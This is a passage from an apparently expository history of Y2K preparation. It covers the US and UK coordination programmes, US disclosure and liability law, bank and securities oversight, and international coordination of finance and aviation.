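Koskinen also found a way to check on the states without relying on their own reports. In spring 1998, federal and state officials exchanged lists of all the data links between them and identified who ran each end. They then began testing the links and reviewing the results every month. Koskinen told reporters that this would provide the first hard information on both sides, because if a link worked, the systems behind it very probably worked too.

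Towns and small businesses had nothing comparable. In a late 1997 survey, about 3,200 of 3,673 cities were behind in their work. Koskinen cited a survey by the bank Wells Fargo in which half of the businesses that knew about Y2K planned to do nothing. Their owners assumed the problem did not concern them because another firm handled their payroll or accounts, and they overlooked the chips in their equipment. Officials in Washington State had found that large construction machines would not start after testers moved the clock forward, because the machines calculated that they had gone 98 years without maintenance.

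The Council tried to reach small firms through two national "action weeks", in October 1998 and March 1999, when the Small Business Administration and other agencies helped them check their systems. In November 1999 Koskinen still expected failures in sectors where many organisations had started late or were waiting to see what happened. Surveys run through trade bodies did not reliably cover businesses outside them, and the Council's figures for small firms were never as good as those for banks or power companies.

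Customers also learned little about individual companies. The law kept companies' answers to the Council's surveys confidential. Koskinen thought this made the answers more candid, and some companies did admit to being behind their industry's targets. But it also kept readers of the Council's summary from knowing whether their own hospital or power company was behind. In early 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem still complained of "extreme reluctance" to disclose compliance in certain key sectors.

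### Britain's Action 2000

Britain made more of this information public. Its national programme, Action 2000, started four months before the American Council, but it started badly. Its chairman, Don Cruickshank, already ran the telecommunications regulator and gave Action 2000 one day a week (Arthur, 1997, *Time ticks by for millennium bug tsar*). Three months after its creation it still had no full-time director, and Computing's *1997 Review* records that some people called it "In-Action 2000". The head of Taskforce 2000, a former government adviser, accused ministers of doing too little, too late (The Independent, *Action on bug `too little, too late'*).

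Action 2000 could not order private firms to make repairs either. Its main instrument was the National Infrastructure Forum, where the big utilities met their most important users. Unlike the American system, the British one had a programme of independent assessment for each key sector. Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge, told Parliament that the regulators themselves had announced the first results for electricity, oil and gas, telecommunications, water and finance on 21 January 1999 (Hansard, 1999). The announcement came two weeks after the American Council's first assessment, which lacked figures.

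The results used three colours. Tech Monitor explains that blue meant no substantial risk of material disruption, amber meant that a company was on course to reach blue in time, and red meant that its planning was insufficient. Action 2000 put the results on its website and, from 9 May, summarised them in advertisements in Sunday newspapers. Hansard (1999) records Beckett's promise that the remaining assessments would be complete and public by July. Some public services went further and published information about individual organisations. In December 1998, according to Hansard (1998), each police force in England and Wales posted online its answers to a government questionnaire.

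A British customer therefore had better grounds for trusting the reports than an American one, who mostly had to rely on what companies told their own trade bodies. But Britain's task was also easier because it had national regulators for its main utilities, while state commissions held much of the responsibility for America's electric utilities. The date change did not show which country's reports were more accurate, because the main services kept running in both. In April 2000 Beckett said the Forum alone was "a remarkable achievement" (Hansard, 2000), though she was praising a programme she had launched.

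### Koskinen's explanation

The Council closed at the end of March 2000, after watching for problems on leap day, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Twenty years later, Koskinen explained why he thought it had worked. He had told cabinet secretaries they could send anyone who knew the agency well and could make decisions on the spot, because there was no time to check with headquarters.

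He also thought that attention from the top mattered more than technical knowledge. Governors, mayors and company presidents did not need to understand the fault. They only had to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting, and the people responsible would want to have progress to report. Some leaders took this up so readily that they asked him to come to their meetings, and he met every month with the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Transportation and the mayor of Washington.

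His other explanation was honesty with the public. Besides the quarterly reports, the Council encouraged "community conversations", public meetings at which local power companies, banks and officials described their progress and took questions. To get them started, he promised city officials that he would attend any they organised in the next couple of weeks. He expected four or five invitations and attended 23 meetings.

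Koskinen, judging his own work, gives most of the credit to persuasion. GAO agreed in 2000 that his leadership and the partnerships had been essential, but gave more credit to Congress and OMB. Federal agencies also faced public grades, monthly reports and a President who had ordered them to put Y2K first. Private firms faced none of these from the Council, so their cooperation is the better test of his method.

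That method ran into trouble almost as soon as he took office. Representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries told him that company lawyers were forbidding them to exchange Y2K information with competitors. The lawyers feared antitrust charges, and lawsuits if any of the information proved wrong.

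## Getting firms to disclose and to comply

A company that published its Y2K test results could save others months of work, because thousands of owners used the same chips and programs. But the results could also give its customers evidence for a lawsuit. FindLaw's *Litigation Already Underway* describes the first Y2K case filed in the United States, in which a Michigan shop called Produce Palace sued the maker of its cash registers. The registers froze whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. The maker, TEC-America, settled for about $250,000. By early 1999, some estimates of the cost of all Y2K litigation had reached $1 trillion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that the reasons firms most often gave for disclosing so little were fear of lawsuits and fear of losing ground to competitors.

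A manufacturer took a legal risk whatever it said about a product. If it admitted that the product had the fault, a customer could use the admission in court, and if it wrongly said the product was sound, the customer could sue over the false statement. To lawyers, at least, saying nothing seemed safer.

The antitrust laws that worried company lawyers forbid competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, and regular meetings between rivals can look like preparation for either. Clinton (1998) pointed out in *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* that the Justice Department had already indicated that competitors who merely shared Y2K solutions would not be breaking the law, but this evidently did not reassure the lawyers enough.

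### What the 1998 act protected

On 14 July 1998 Clinton spoke publicly about a "good Samaritan" law to encourage companies to share what they knew. Congress passed it within three months, and he signed it on 19 October. U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) gave some protection to any "year 2000 statement", meaning any communication about Y2K in any form, including a telephone remark about a test result. It gave more protection to a "readiness disclosure", a written statement about a firm's own systems, products or services that the firm had approved and clearly labelled as a disclosure.

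The additional protection limited the use of labelled notices as evidence. If a manufacturer published such a notice saying that one of its pump controllers would stop on 1 January 2000, a customer who sued after their pump stopped could not use the notice to prove that the controller was faulty and needed other evidence, such as a test. The customer could still use the notice to claim that the manufacturer had announced in advance that it would break a contract. A judge could also admit the notice if the manufacturer had published it in bad faith.

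If the manufacturer had instead said the controller was sound, and it failed, the customer had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the statement was important and that the manufacturer had known it was false, had meant to deceive, or had been reckless about whether it was accurate. The usual standard in civil cases is lower, requiring only that a claim be more likely true than not. This rule covered all statements about Y2K, with or without a label.

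Trade bodies collected test results from their members and could not repeat every test, so Congress gave extra protection to anyone who passed on another's statement. They were not liable for recklessness if they said that they had not verified the information or if they named its source. The law also protected users who warned one another about a product. If a hospital reported that a supplier's monitor had failed a test, the supplier could win a defamation case only by proving, again with clear and convincing evidence, that the hospital knew the report was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

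Under other clauses, a progress report did not normally change a contract or warranty, so a company could describe its plans without creating a new guarantee. A notice on a company's website was enough in most disputes over whether the company had given adequate notice about Y2K, but not in those involving injury or serious property damage.

For surveys such as the Council's, a federal agency could label its questions a special data-gathering request. The agency then could not release the answers under the Freedom of Information Act or pass them to anyone else without the company's consent, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit. The protection covered only the answers, so an agency or a plaintiff could still obtain the underlying facts by other legal means.

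The antitrust exemption allowed competitors to cooperate to correct or avoid Y2K failures and to exchange information for that purpose. It did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market, or fix prices or output, and it ended in July 2001.

Congress also protected statements made from 14 July 1998, the day of Clinton's speech, so that companies would have no reason to wait for the law. Firms could designate written statements made since January 1996 as readiness disclosures if they notified the recipients or posted a notice online within 45 days of the law taking effect.

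### What the act left exposed

The law covered only what firms said about Y2K, and Clinton stressed when he signed it that a company was still liable if its product failed. The manufacturer in the example could publish its notice without creating evidence against itself, but it might still have to pay for the stopped pump.

Under the law, regulators kept all their powers to demand information and act on it. The law did not cover claims to consumers in advertisements or sales offers for household products. Firms selling Y2K repair tools or services could rely on the law to protect their sales claims only if they warned buyers that it might reduce the buyers' legal rights.

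The act's largest gap was that, in lawsuits under the securities laws, it did not protect statements in company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, or in documents offering shares for sale. A public company that was far behind therefore had more legal protection if it told a rival than if it told its shareholders in these documents. Congress presumably did not want to weaken the rules against misleading shareholders.

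The act made disclosure less risky for firms that had some reason to disclose, such as a shared grid or a customer who kept asking. It did not require disclosure, so firms without such a reason could stay silent.

### How much sharing followed

In telecommunications, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in February 1999 that more than 80% of public network systems had been tested and were considered compliant. The first tests of whether different networks would work together had found no significant problems, and companies in the United States and abroad had set up networks to warn one another of faults. A month later the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, called itself "guardedly optimistic", according to Nunno.

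It is harder to say how much of this the law caused. Nunno also notes that a group of 23 federal agencies began working with telephone companies on a study of the fault in March 1997, nineteen months before Clinton signed the law. Because telephone companies had to connect their networks every day, they would have needed joint tests even without the law. The power industry's regional conferences are better evidence of the law's effect, because industry leaders started them only once it was in place.

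Elsewhere the law seems to have worked slowly. Four months after it took effect, the Senate committee complained that cooperation "has not been forthcoming". In July 1999 Senator Patrick Leahy, who had helped write it, said that the law was working and that companies were sharing solutions and test results. Both could have been right when they spoke, but Leahy was defending his own law and gave no figures.

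FindLaw's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, a legal commentary, predicted that the National Association of Manufacturers would press the next Congress to go further by limiting damages and closing "loopholes" in the act.

### The Y2K Act of 1999

Congress took up liability for the failures themselves in January 1999. The *Y2K Act* (1999) applied to lawsuits filed after 1 January 1999 over actual or potential failures before 2003. It excluded claims for physical injury or death, enforcement by regulators, and almost all claims under the securities laws.

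The Y2K Act's main procedural change was a waiting period before lawsuits. A business with a faulty stock-control program, for example, first had to write to the supplier, describing the defect, the resulting loss and the remedy it wanted, and naming someone who could negotiate. The supplier had 30 days to reply. If it offered to repair the program or settle the dispute out of court, it got another 60 days to do so, so the business might wait 90 days before suing. If the supplier did not reply within the 30 days, or replied without saying what it would do, the business could sue without waiting any longer. A business that wanted only a court order making the supplier act could go straight to court.

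Congress limited punitive damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish, when the defendant was small. This meant an individual worth no more than $500,000 or an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time employees. If C is the compensation, the most that such a defendant had to pay in punitive damages was

min(3C, $250,000)

A small firm that owed $50,000 in compensation could owe up to $150,000 more, and one that owed $200,000 could owe up to $250,000 more. This limit did not protect a defendant who had specifically intended the harm.

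The act also changed how several defendants shared a loss. Under the traditional rule of joint liability, which many states had already relaxed, a plaintiff could collect the full amount from any one defendant. The act made each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, except in contract cases. If a shop lost $100,000 and a court found the software supplier 20% responsible and the hardware maker 80%, the software supplier owed $20,000. The supplier owed more if the hardware maker could not pay, and it could owe the full amount if it had knowingly committed fraud.

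Another clause mattered most for failures that spread from firm to firm. A business could generally recover lost profits or the cost of an interruption only if a contract allowed it or the losses resulted directly from damage to property. For example, a bakery might close for a week because a failure at a flour mill had stopped its supplier's deliveries. It could not recover its lost sales from the mill, because it had no contract with the mill and none of its property was damaged. State courts often applied a similar rule, but the Justice Department thought the version in an earlier draft of the bill went much further.

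Plaintiffs also could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided by using information they had or should have had, including warnings from the defendant. A manufacturer that disclosed a fault and explained how to fix it could therefore shift later losses onto customers who ignored the warning. The 1998 law had not given manufacturers this reason to disclose.

Some provisions dealt with mortgages and regulatory penalties rather than suppliers. For at least the first four weeks of 2000, lenders could not foreclose on a home over a mortgage payment that a Y2K failure had blocked. Companies that briefly broke federal monitoring or reporting rules because of a Y2K failure could escape a penalty only if they had made a good-faith effort to prevent the failure, started correcting the violation immediately and told the regulator within 72 hours.

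### Did the limits weaken the incentive to repair?

Supporters of the Y2K Act argued that firms should spend the remaining months repairing systems instead of preparing for lawsuits. Senator John McCain said in the Senate debate of 1 July 1999, printed in the Congressional Record as *Y2K Act* (1999), that the law would let businesses "concentrate their efforts for the next 6 months" on preventing problems. The House had just approved the final text by 404 votes to 24.

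The Justice Department had made the opposing case in a letter on 1 May, when the bill was at an earlier stage. It argued that reducing what defendants might owe would also reduce their incentive to prevent failures. It also doubted that the bill would stop frivolous lawsuits, since people who sue without good grounds do so whatever the liability rules. Leahy thought the objection still applied to the final version, and warned that companies might stop worrying about repairs because Congress had taken care of them. The American Bar Association supported a waiting period and encouraged disclosure, but opposed the federal limits on damages.

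The objection is stronger for suppliers than for firms repairing their own systems. A bank that didn't repair its own ledger would be unable to do business, regardless of any damages a court later awarded its customers. A company that had sold a faulty controller years earlier would lose little when the controller stopped in someone else's factory, apart from its reputation and any damages it had to pay. Limits on damages could therefore weaken the incentive to make repairs mainly for suppliers. Suppliers were still bound by their contracts, which the act generally required courts to enforce as written.

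Congress could have reduced the problem by protecting only firms that had tried to repair their systems. It did this in the rule on regulatory penalties by requiring a good-faith effort. But a supplier that had done nothing before 2000 could still benefit from the limits on punitive damages and lost profits. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act*, acknowledged this danger and said the administration would watch for companies that had done "little or nothing" and then used the act to defeat valid claims.

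President Clinton signed the Y2K Act on 20 July 1999, less than six months before the date change. By then most large organisations had finished their repairs or were testing them, so the law could not have brought much of the benefit McCain predicted or the harm Leahy feared. If Congress had passed the same law in 1996, the Justice Department's objection would have been much more serious.

### Ninety-five lawsuits

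The predicted surge in litigation did not happen. Nextgov's *GAO finds few Y2K-related lawsuits* (2000) contrasted the forecast of $1 trillion with fewer than 100 cases. The count came from GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000), which Senators Leahy and Ernest Hollings, both opponents of the law, had requested.

GAO found 95 cases that raised Y2K issues, 53 of which were filed too early for the act to apply. A party invoked the act in 18 of the other 42, and in 15 of those the defendant did so first. Defendants mostly used it to move cases from state to federal courts or to challenge class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many. Only six cases involved the act's provisions for settling disputes out of court.

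Plaintiffs filed two of the 95 cases in 1997, 51 in 1998, 41 in 1999 and one in 2000. In most of the 18 cases that invoked the act, customers wanted a manufacturer to pay for replacing or upgrading a system so that it would work in 2000. The date change itself brought hardly any new cases because it caused few serious failures, so the act deserves little credit for the lack of later lawsuits.

Insurance cases followed the same pattern. Companies such as Xerox and GTE wanted their insurers to pay for Y2K upgrades, and the court in one of the Xerox cases ruled that the act did not apply to insurance disputes. Kmart's insurers argued that they owed nothing because the retailer had spent the money to comply with the 1998 disclosure act, although that act required no repairs.

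GAO's count of Y2K cases is probably too low. Only Hawaii and New Jersey could search their court records for such cases, and the federal courts, with more than 200,000 civil cases a year, did not track them. GAO relied on legal databases and on lists kept by law firms and publishers. It also could not count disputes that ended in a repair after a letter, because nobody published the letters. If the waiting period worked as Congress intended, the disputes it resolved would be missing from the count. Even if the true total was several times higher, it was still far below what people had feared.

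### Examining the banks

Bank examiners could enter a bank, read its records and rate what they found, so regulators did not have to persuade banks to disclose information. But the regulators started slowly. When two senators asked six financial regulators about Y2K in February and April 1997, the SEC described detailed plans, while some of the others showed little more than a general awareness of the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Shortly after the first inquiry, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates five federal agencies' supervision of banks, savings institutions and credit unions, issued guidelines for examiners. Congress later passed a law to ensure that all the financial regulators could examine Y2K work.

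The FFIEC divided the work into stages and set a deadline for each. Banks were to have a written testing plan by 30 June 1998 and to begin testing their most important internal systems by 1 September. They were to finish most of those tests by the end of the year and to start testing with outside partners by 31 March 1999. By 30 June 1999 they were to complete the tests and put nearly all the repaired systems into use. A bank that fell behind would miss a deadline while it still had at least six months to catch up.

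The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many of the smaller banks, had examined every institution it regulated by the end of May 1998, a month ahead of schedule. It published the results (FDIC 1998).

| Rating | Institutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 5,296 | 88% |
| Needs improvement | 695 | 12% |
| Unsatisfactory | 43 | under 1% |
| Total | 6,034 | |

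A satisfactory rating meant that a bank's managers were doing acceptable work in all the main phases on the day of the examination, not that the bank was ready for 2000. "Needs improvement" meant the managers were late but could correct most of the problems quickly. The FDIC gave the lowest rating where managers had failed to take the necessary steps.

Examiners returned to the unsatisfactory banks at least once a quarter. In all 43 cases, either the managers promised to correct the problems or the FDIC took formal action against the bank. The FDIC had prepared standard wording for such orders so that it could issue them quickly. In a later letter, it also warned that laggards might have to pay civil penalties or be refused permission for transactions that needed its approval. A refusal could do more harm than a fine to a bank that wanted to expand.

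In October 1998 the regulators turned some of their earlier guidance into minimum standards. They did so under a law on bank safety and kept discretion over whether to act against violations, according to OCC (1998), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. *Year 2000 Bank Examinations*, in the trade newsletter Financial Services Regulatory Report, called this the first specific discussion of enforcement. A regulator could now require a bank with inadequate preparations to submit a plan the regulator would accept. The same newsletter had reported concern that many banks' efforts were inadequate or non-existent, which is hard to reconcile with the FDIC's 88%. The ratings were more systematic evidence, but they measured progress before most of the testing had begun.

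The FFIEC reported that 95% of banks, savings institutions and credit unions had satisfactory ratings by February 1999, and 99% by 30 June. These figures cover more institutions than the FDIC's table, so the rise from 88% is only a rough measure of improvement. But the standard had become harder to meet, because examiners were now judging test results as well as plans.

This supervision took a lot of staff. FFIEC's *Annual Report 1999* (2000) records an agreement in April 1999 that let the agencies lend one another examiners if Y2K work required it. Regulators also assessed the companies that supplied banks with software and computing services, because a small bank might run almost none of its own systems.

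### Public companies and stockbrokers

The SEC oversaw thousands of companies but did not inspect their computers. It could require them to tell investors about anything important to their business, and its staff issued bulletins saying that this included Y2K. In November 1997, Senator Bennett introduced a bill to force the SEC to require more disclosure, and the threat of legislation led the agency to increase its efforts.

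Early disclosure was poor. In filings from March 1998, some companies left out Y2K on the grounds that it was not a material threat to their business. Many told Senate staff privately that they would rather pay SEC fines than see their share price fall. If disclosure lowered the share price of a $1 billion company by 1%, shareholders would lose $10 million, so a smaller fine would not make disclosure worthwhile.

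After a hearing in June 1998, the SEC issued a formal interpretation of its rules, saying it expected companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. In February 1999 the Senate committee still found companies reluctant to report that they were behind. Companies decided for themselves what was material and wrote their own disclosures, and the SEC had no examiners who could check their systems.

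The SEC had more power over broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, because they must register with it to operate. It required all but the smallest to file reports on their Y2K readiness in August 1998 and April 1999. In autumn 1998 it brought proceedings against several dozen firms that had filed late, incompletely or not at all. Failure to file a form on time is much easier to prove than a misjudgment of what is material, so the SEC could act within weeks. The penalties showed brokers that the SEC would enforce its deadlines, but a firm could file a complete report and still have faulty computers. The securities industry's joint tests, which the Senate committee called expansive, were better evidence of readiness.

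### Nuclear plants

In May 1998, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to the operators of all US nuclear power plants, giving them 90 days to state whether they had a Y2K programme. By 1 July 1999, they had to confirm in writing that each plant was ready or report what work remained. The operators needed licences from the commission, so a false answer could have cost them far more than the repairs.

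All 103 operating plants met the July deadline. Operators reported that 68 were ready and the other 35 still had work to do, but only on systems not needed for safety. According to the title of GAO's testimony that October, listed in LegiStorm's *GAO Reports by subject "Y2K"*, the industry was "reported nearly ready" but could do more to reduce the risk.

Owners of non-nuclear power plants answered only the industry's voluntary surveys. These plants produced about four-fifths of US electricity, so when Koskinen said in November 1999 that 99% of the supply was ready, most of that supply came from plants that had prepared without a federal demand to confirm their readiness. The demand on nuclear plants gave the commission a signed answer for each plant, with a named operator responsible for it. There is little sign that it made nuclear plants readier than the rest, although their safety systems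 may have needed more careful checks.

### Health care

Health care had no bank-style examinations and no common deadline. In January 1998 a federal group wrote to more than 16,000 manufacturers of medical and scientific products to ask whether their products would work in 2000. Fifteen months later, according to Nunno, many of the more than 1,900 that made equipment with computer components had still not provided the information. The group put the answers it received in a public database, but a hospital whose supplier had not replied had to test the equipment itself or keep asking.

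The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem cited a report by the technology research firm Gartner Group that 64% of hospitals, mostly smaller ones, had no plans to test their repairs. It also reported that 90% of doctors' offices were unaware of how Y2K might affect them. In a March 1999 survey by the American Hospital Association, most hospitals expected to be ready by January 2000, but their expectations are weak evidence because so many hospitals had planned no tests.

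The date change did not cause widespread failures in hospitals, but misdated Medicare claims later showed that many providers had not repaired their own systems.

### Did compulsion make the difference?

In a February 1999 report, the committee listed insurance, investment services and banking, all heavily regulated, as the industries furthest ahead. The table lists the main federal instrument in several sectors alongside the committee's figures from that report.

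| Sector | Main federal instrument | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, savings institutions and credit unions | Examination, ratings and penalties | 95% had satisfactory ratings |
| Telephone networks | Surveys and cooperation on testing | Over 80% of public network systems compliant |
| Electric utilities | Voluntary surveys, with written confirmation for nuclear plants | About 50% had finished repairs by December 1998 |
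| Hospitals | Voluntary requests and surveys | 64% had no plans to test repairs |
| Small businesses | Advice and publicity | Over 40% planned no action |

The percentages measure different things, so the table gives only a rough order. We would expect the same order if regulation had made no difference. Banks calculate interest from dates, cannot operate for a day without computers and had money for repairs. Many small hospitals had little money, and a doctor could see patients with a paper diary. Insurers were already among the leaders in February 1999, but in December a GAO report listed by LegiStorm said that state insurance regulators had "accelerated oversight" and still left some gaps. Insurers' own need for correct dates probably explains much of their lead.

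The evidence for an effect is better among small firms. In mid-1998, 88% of the banks the FDIC supervised, most of them small, were making satisfactory progress. Half a year later, more than 40% of the country's 14 million small businesses still planned to do nothing. Small banks relied on dates more than most shops did, which accounts for some of the difference. But many small businesses had assumed the problem did not concern them, and a bank could not go on assuming this after an examiner had visited. The link is more direct for the 43 banks with the lowest rating, because the FDIC identified the failure and then obtained a promise or took formal action.

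Required reports were less effective when nobody checked them. The clearest evidence is from the SEC in March 1998, when many companies preferred to risk a fine rather than make the disclosures the law required. Reporting worked better for brokers and nuclear operators, who needed a licence or registration from the agency they reported to. Legal protection for speech worked best where firms already needed one another's information, as in electric power, but it had not brought in most of the missing answers from medical device makers by April 1999.

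Examining firms was the most effective method, but it depended on having examiners already in place. The FDIC could reach 6,034 banks by mid-1998 because it had trained examiners and the right to enter. No agency had examiners for 14 million small businesses, or the time to train them.

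## Coordinating between countries

American bank examiners could not inspect a power station in Egypt or an airport in Indonesia, but failures there could affect other countries through payments, flights, telephone calls and fuel supplies. Computerworld's *United Nations tackle Y2K* (1998) reports that Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations, warned in December 1998 that an unprepared country could harm others and said there was still no reliable overview of the world's readiness.

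The World Bank had the best early information on poorer countries. Its infoDev programme, which helps developing countries use information technology, began telling governments about Y2K in 1997. Between October and December 1998, the Bank surveyed 139 developing countries and found that only 39.5% had both a national Y2K coordinator and a plan (Amenta and Alfred, 1999, *The Millennium Bug & Development*). The other 84 or so lacked one or both, so foreign governments might not have known whom to contact there about Y2K.

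### From a UN meeting to a small centre

On 11 December 1998 Kamal, who chaired the UN's Working Group on Informatics, brought official Y2K representatives from more than 120 countries to New York. United Nations (1998) lists nine countries whose coordinators helped organise the meeting, including Bulgaria, Chile, South Africa and the United States. Joseph Connor, the UN's head of management, told the delegates that they had 386 days left, only about 260 working days, and that nobody would get to some systems in time. Many delegates were new to the subject. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem quotes Koskinen's later remark that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there".

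The delegates wanted a body that could connect the separate efforts, and the IY2KCC opened in Washington two months later, with Bruce McConnell as its director. The World Bank paid for it, and several governments contributed in kind. The UK government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), a review of Britain's Y2K programme, gives the United States much of the credit for how quickly the IY2KCC was set up. American officials had realised that giving money to the World Bank would not be enough, and they quickly found senior people to start the work.

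The centre worked under UN auspices but was never formally part of the UN or the World Bank. Its staff could approach a government with the backing of both institutions without waiting for either to approve each step. The British review says that the centre worked by consensus and was able to ignore the usual procedures because people thought this would set no precedent. The centre was due to close in March 2000, so no government had to worry that it was creating a permanent agency.

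This informality did not help with spending, which still needed approval through formal channels. Some institutions moved too slowly to be useful. The International Y2K Cooperation Center recalls that towards the end of 1999, people working on Y2K made a habit of "pushing on any open door," asking an institution for help once and going elsewhere if it showed little interest.

### How the centre worked

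The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC) helped national coordinators share information but did almost no repair work itself. It sent a bulletin about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, and coordinators also used a shared e-mail list. A steering committee of national coordinators and international bodies met five times and held frequent conference calls. Its members came from countries as different as Japan, Morocco, Iceland and Chile.

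Much of the work was regional, because neighbours often shared power lines, pipelines and air routes. According to *Koskinen Remarks to APEC Y2K Symposium*, the centre organised 45 conferences in eight regions, and the World Bank helped coordinators to attend. The regional meetings worked especially well in East Africa, southern Africa and South America, according to the British review. Countries that rarely lead international efforts often led these, which weakened the belief that Y2K was a Western problem for the West to fix. The European Union had far more money and staff, but did not create a high-level group on cross-border problems until June 1999.

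More than 170 countries sent delegates to a second UN meeting that month. After the opening speeches, the coordinators met in closed session to speak frankly about their readiness, according to the United Nations' *Second Global Meeting of National Y2K Coordinators Begins at Headquarters* (1999). Koskinen judged that nearly all of the countries had a serious national programme by then.

Some countries needed people as well as information. The IY2KCC recruited a corps of volunteers to help national coordinators repair critical systems in telecommunications, utilities, finance, medicine and transport (Government Executive, *International Y2K effort launched*, 1999). Britain's National Health Service provided a team that advised coordinators over the internet and visited 13 countries to check their preparations.

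The centre also arranged in advance who would help if a country could not cope. Regional authorities would try first. The World Bank, the UN Development Programme and others would then help national officials find the cause and suggest repairs, while the UN's humanitarian office coordinated donations of food and clothing, according to Government Executive (1999). The Group of Eight large economies, other donors and the International Monetary Fund were also in the network. The network never had to deal with a serious failure, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

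For the date change, 159 countries agreed to report their status to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which published it online. On 4 January 2000 the center's director, Bruce McConnell, told the steering committee that 142 had done so. Only two of their reports mentioned outages, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2000). A temperature gauge had failed at an aluminium plant in Venezuela, and Rwanda's customs service expected to work by hand until March.

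Countries had different standards for reporting faults. Japan required institutions even in its remotest regions to report anything that might be a Y2K fault, while McConnell thought most other governments had asked only for serious ones. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada, had reported no incidents to the centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. A country with no reported incidents had probably avoided a major disruption, but the reports are a poor basis for counting small failures.

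### What the aid and loans paid for

Developed countries gave more than $100 million in direct Y2K assistance to developing and emerging economies. The World Bank lent another $169 million specifically for Y2K.

The grants mostly paid for planning and advice. By mid-1999 infoDev had given more than $15 million to over 90 countries, an average of roughly $170,000 each. A government could use that to survey its systems, write a national plan and make some repairs, but not to replace a telephone network. The programme also held 18 regional seminars for 1,500 senior officials, published a guide in five languages and sent consultants to help with contingency plans. Britain's £10 million was the first and largest contribution. Only half of the money went to the least developed countries, partly because their governments had learned of Y2K late and had more urgent concerns.

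Three countries received about $159 million, nearly all of the World Bank's Y2K lending. Malaysia borrowed $100 million to repair government systems, coordinate work in key sectors and plan for disruptions, according to World Bank text reproduced in *Poverty in Malaysia* (2009). SUNS (1999), a newsletter on trade and development, reported loans of about $30 million to Argentina and $29 million to Sri Lanka.

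Some governments helped other countries directly. The United States spent $15.75 million in Egypt on electricity, telecommunications, health, water, sewage and civil aviation. Britain's Meteorological Office spent over £1 million replacing faulty weather equipment abroad, because forecasts for international flights depend on observations from many countries. According to the British review, some countries that had ignored the office's advice had failures at the date change.

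This was little money for the size of the task. The World Bank conservatively estimated that fixing telephone systems in sub-Saharan Africa alone would cost $200 million, about twice the direct assistance for all sectors worldwide. Aid probably did more to get governments organised. Within about six months of the first UN meeting, another 38 countries in the Bank's survey had appointed coordinators, raising the share with coordinators from 39.5% to 67%.

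### Finance

Banks and their regulators began to organise internationally before the UN did. In April 1998 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, hosted a round table on Y2K. Afterwards four international committees, for banking supervision, payment systems, insurance and securities, formed the Joint Year 2000 Council. BIS (1998) acknowledged that only the private sector could make sure that computer programs were ready and properly tested. Large financial firms formed their own group, Global 2000, to work alongside the regulators.

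The Joint Year 2000 Council published guidance, kept a worldwide list of contacts and held regional meetings. It could not compel banks to act, but national supervisors could. In July 1999, too few banks had joined the compulsory tests run by S.W.I.F.T., the network that carries payment messages between banks. The Council asked national supervisors to consider checking whether each bank had passed, according to BIS's *Joint Year 2000 Council's Round Table meeting indicates progress on readiness* (1999).

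An international payment passes through the computers of several organisations. When a company in Frankfurt pays a supplier in New York, its bank sends an instruction to an American bank, and a clearing system settles what the banks owe one another.

The New York Clearing House, an American settlement company, organised an end-to-end test of international payments. On the weekend of 12 and 13 June 1999, banks and payment systems in the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia, France, Hong Kong and elsewhere processed payments as if the dates were 3 and 4 January 2000, the first two business days of the new year. German banks had rehearsed among themselves on 31 May. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reported no Y2K problems, according to IT World Canada's *Banks emerge unscathed from Y2K test*.

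The Bundesbank's result covered only the German side, and the Bundesbank said that banks planned no other international test. In *Year 2000 Readiness of Banks and Bank Supervisors*, the Basle Committee, which brings together banking supervisors, suggested that banks unable to test every connection themselves share results, so that one bank's test could stand in for another's. The committee had also found that banks would not all close the old year and open the new one on the same days, because only some countries had a public holiday on 31 December or 3 January.

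### Aviation

Airlines depended on dozens of foreign airports and air traffic services, and two bodies divided the work of checking them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, dealt with national aviation authorities. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, visited the airports and air traffic services that its members used outside North America. By April 1999, IATA had visited the world's 72 largest international airports, according to FlightGlobal.

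ICAO and IATA at first intended to "enforce" compliance by publishing their assessments, FlightGlobal reported. Instead, IATA signed confidentiality agreements with countries and aviation bodies, according to Business Travel News' *With Clock Ticking, Some Fly In The Face Of Y2K*. ICAO opened its database only to member states, and IATA opened its own to airlines. Airlines could therefore avoid unprepared airports, but passengers could not look up which airports were unprepared. ICAO and IATA may have had to accept secrecy to get access at all. But secrecy does not seem to have produced better information. The IY2KCC concluded that confidential data on airports were usually no more accurate than public data, and sometimes less accurate.

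The two bodies also planned for the failure of an air traffic centre. In Asia and the Pacific, they considered making some routes one-way and increasing the interval between aircraft from 10 to 15 minutes, according to Jeziorski and Learmount. A route that had carried six aircraft an hour would carry four. The wider spacing would let crews fly safely using their own navigation equipment, without talking to the ground. ICAO's European office wrote a similar plan for reporting faults quickly and asked governments to endorse it by 15 April 1999.

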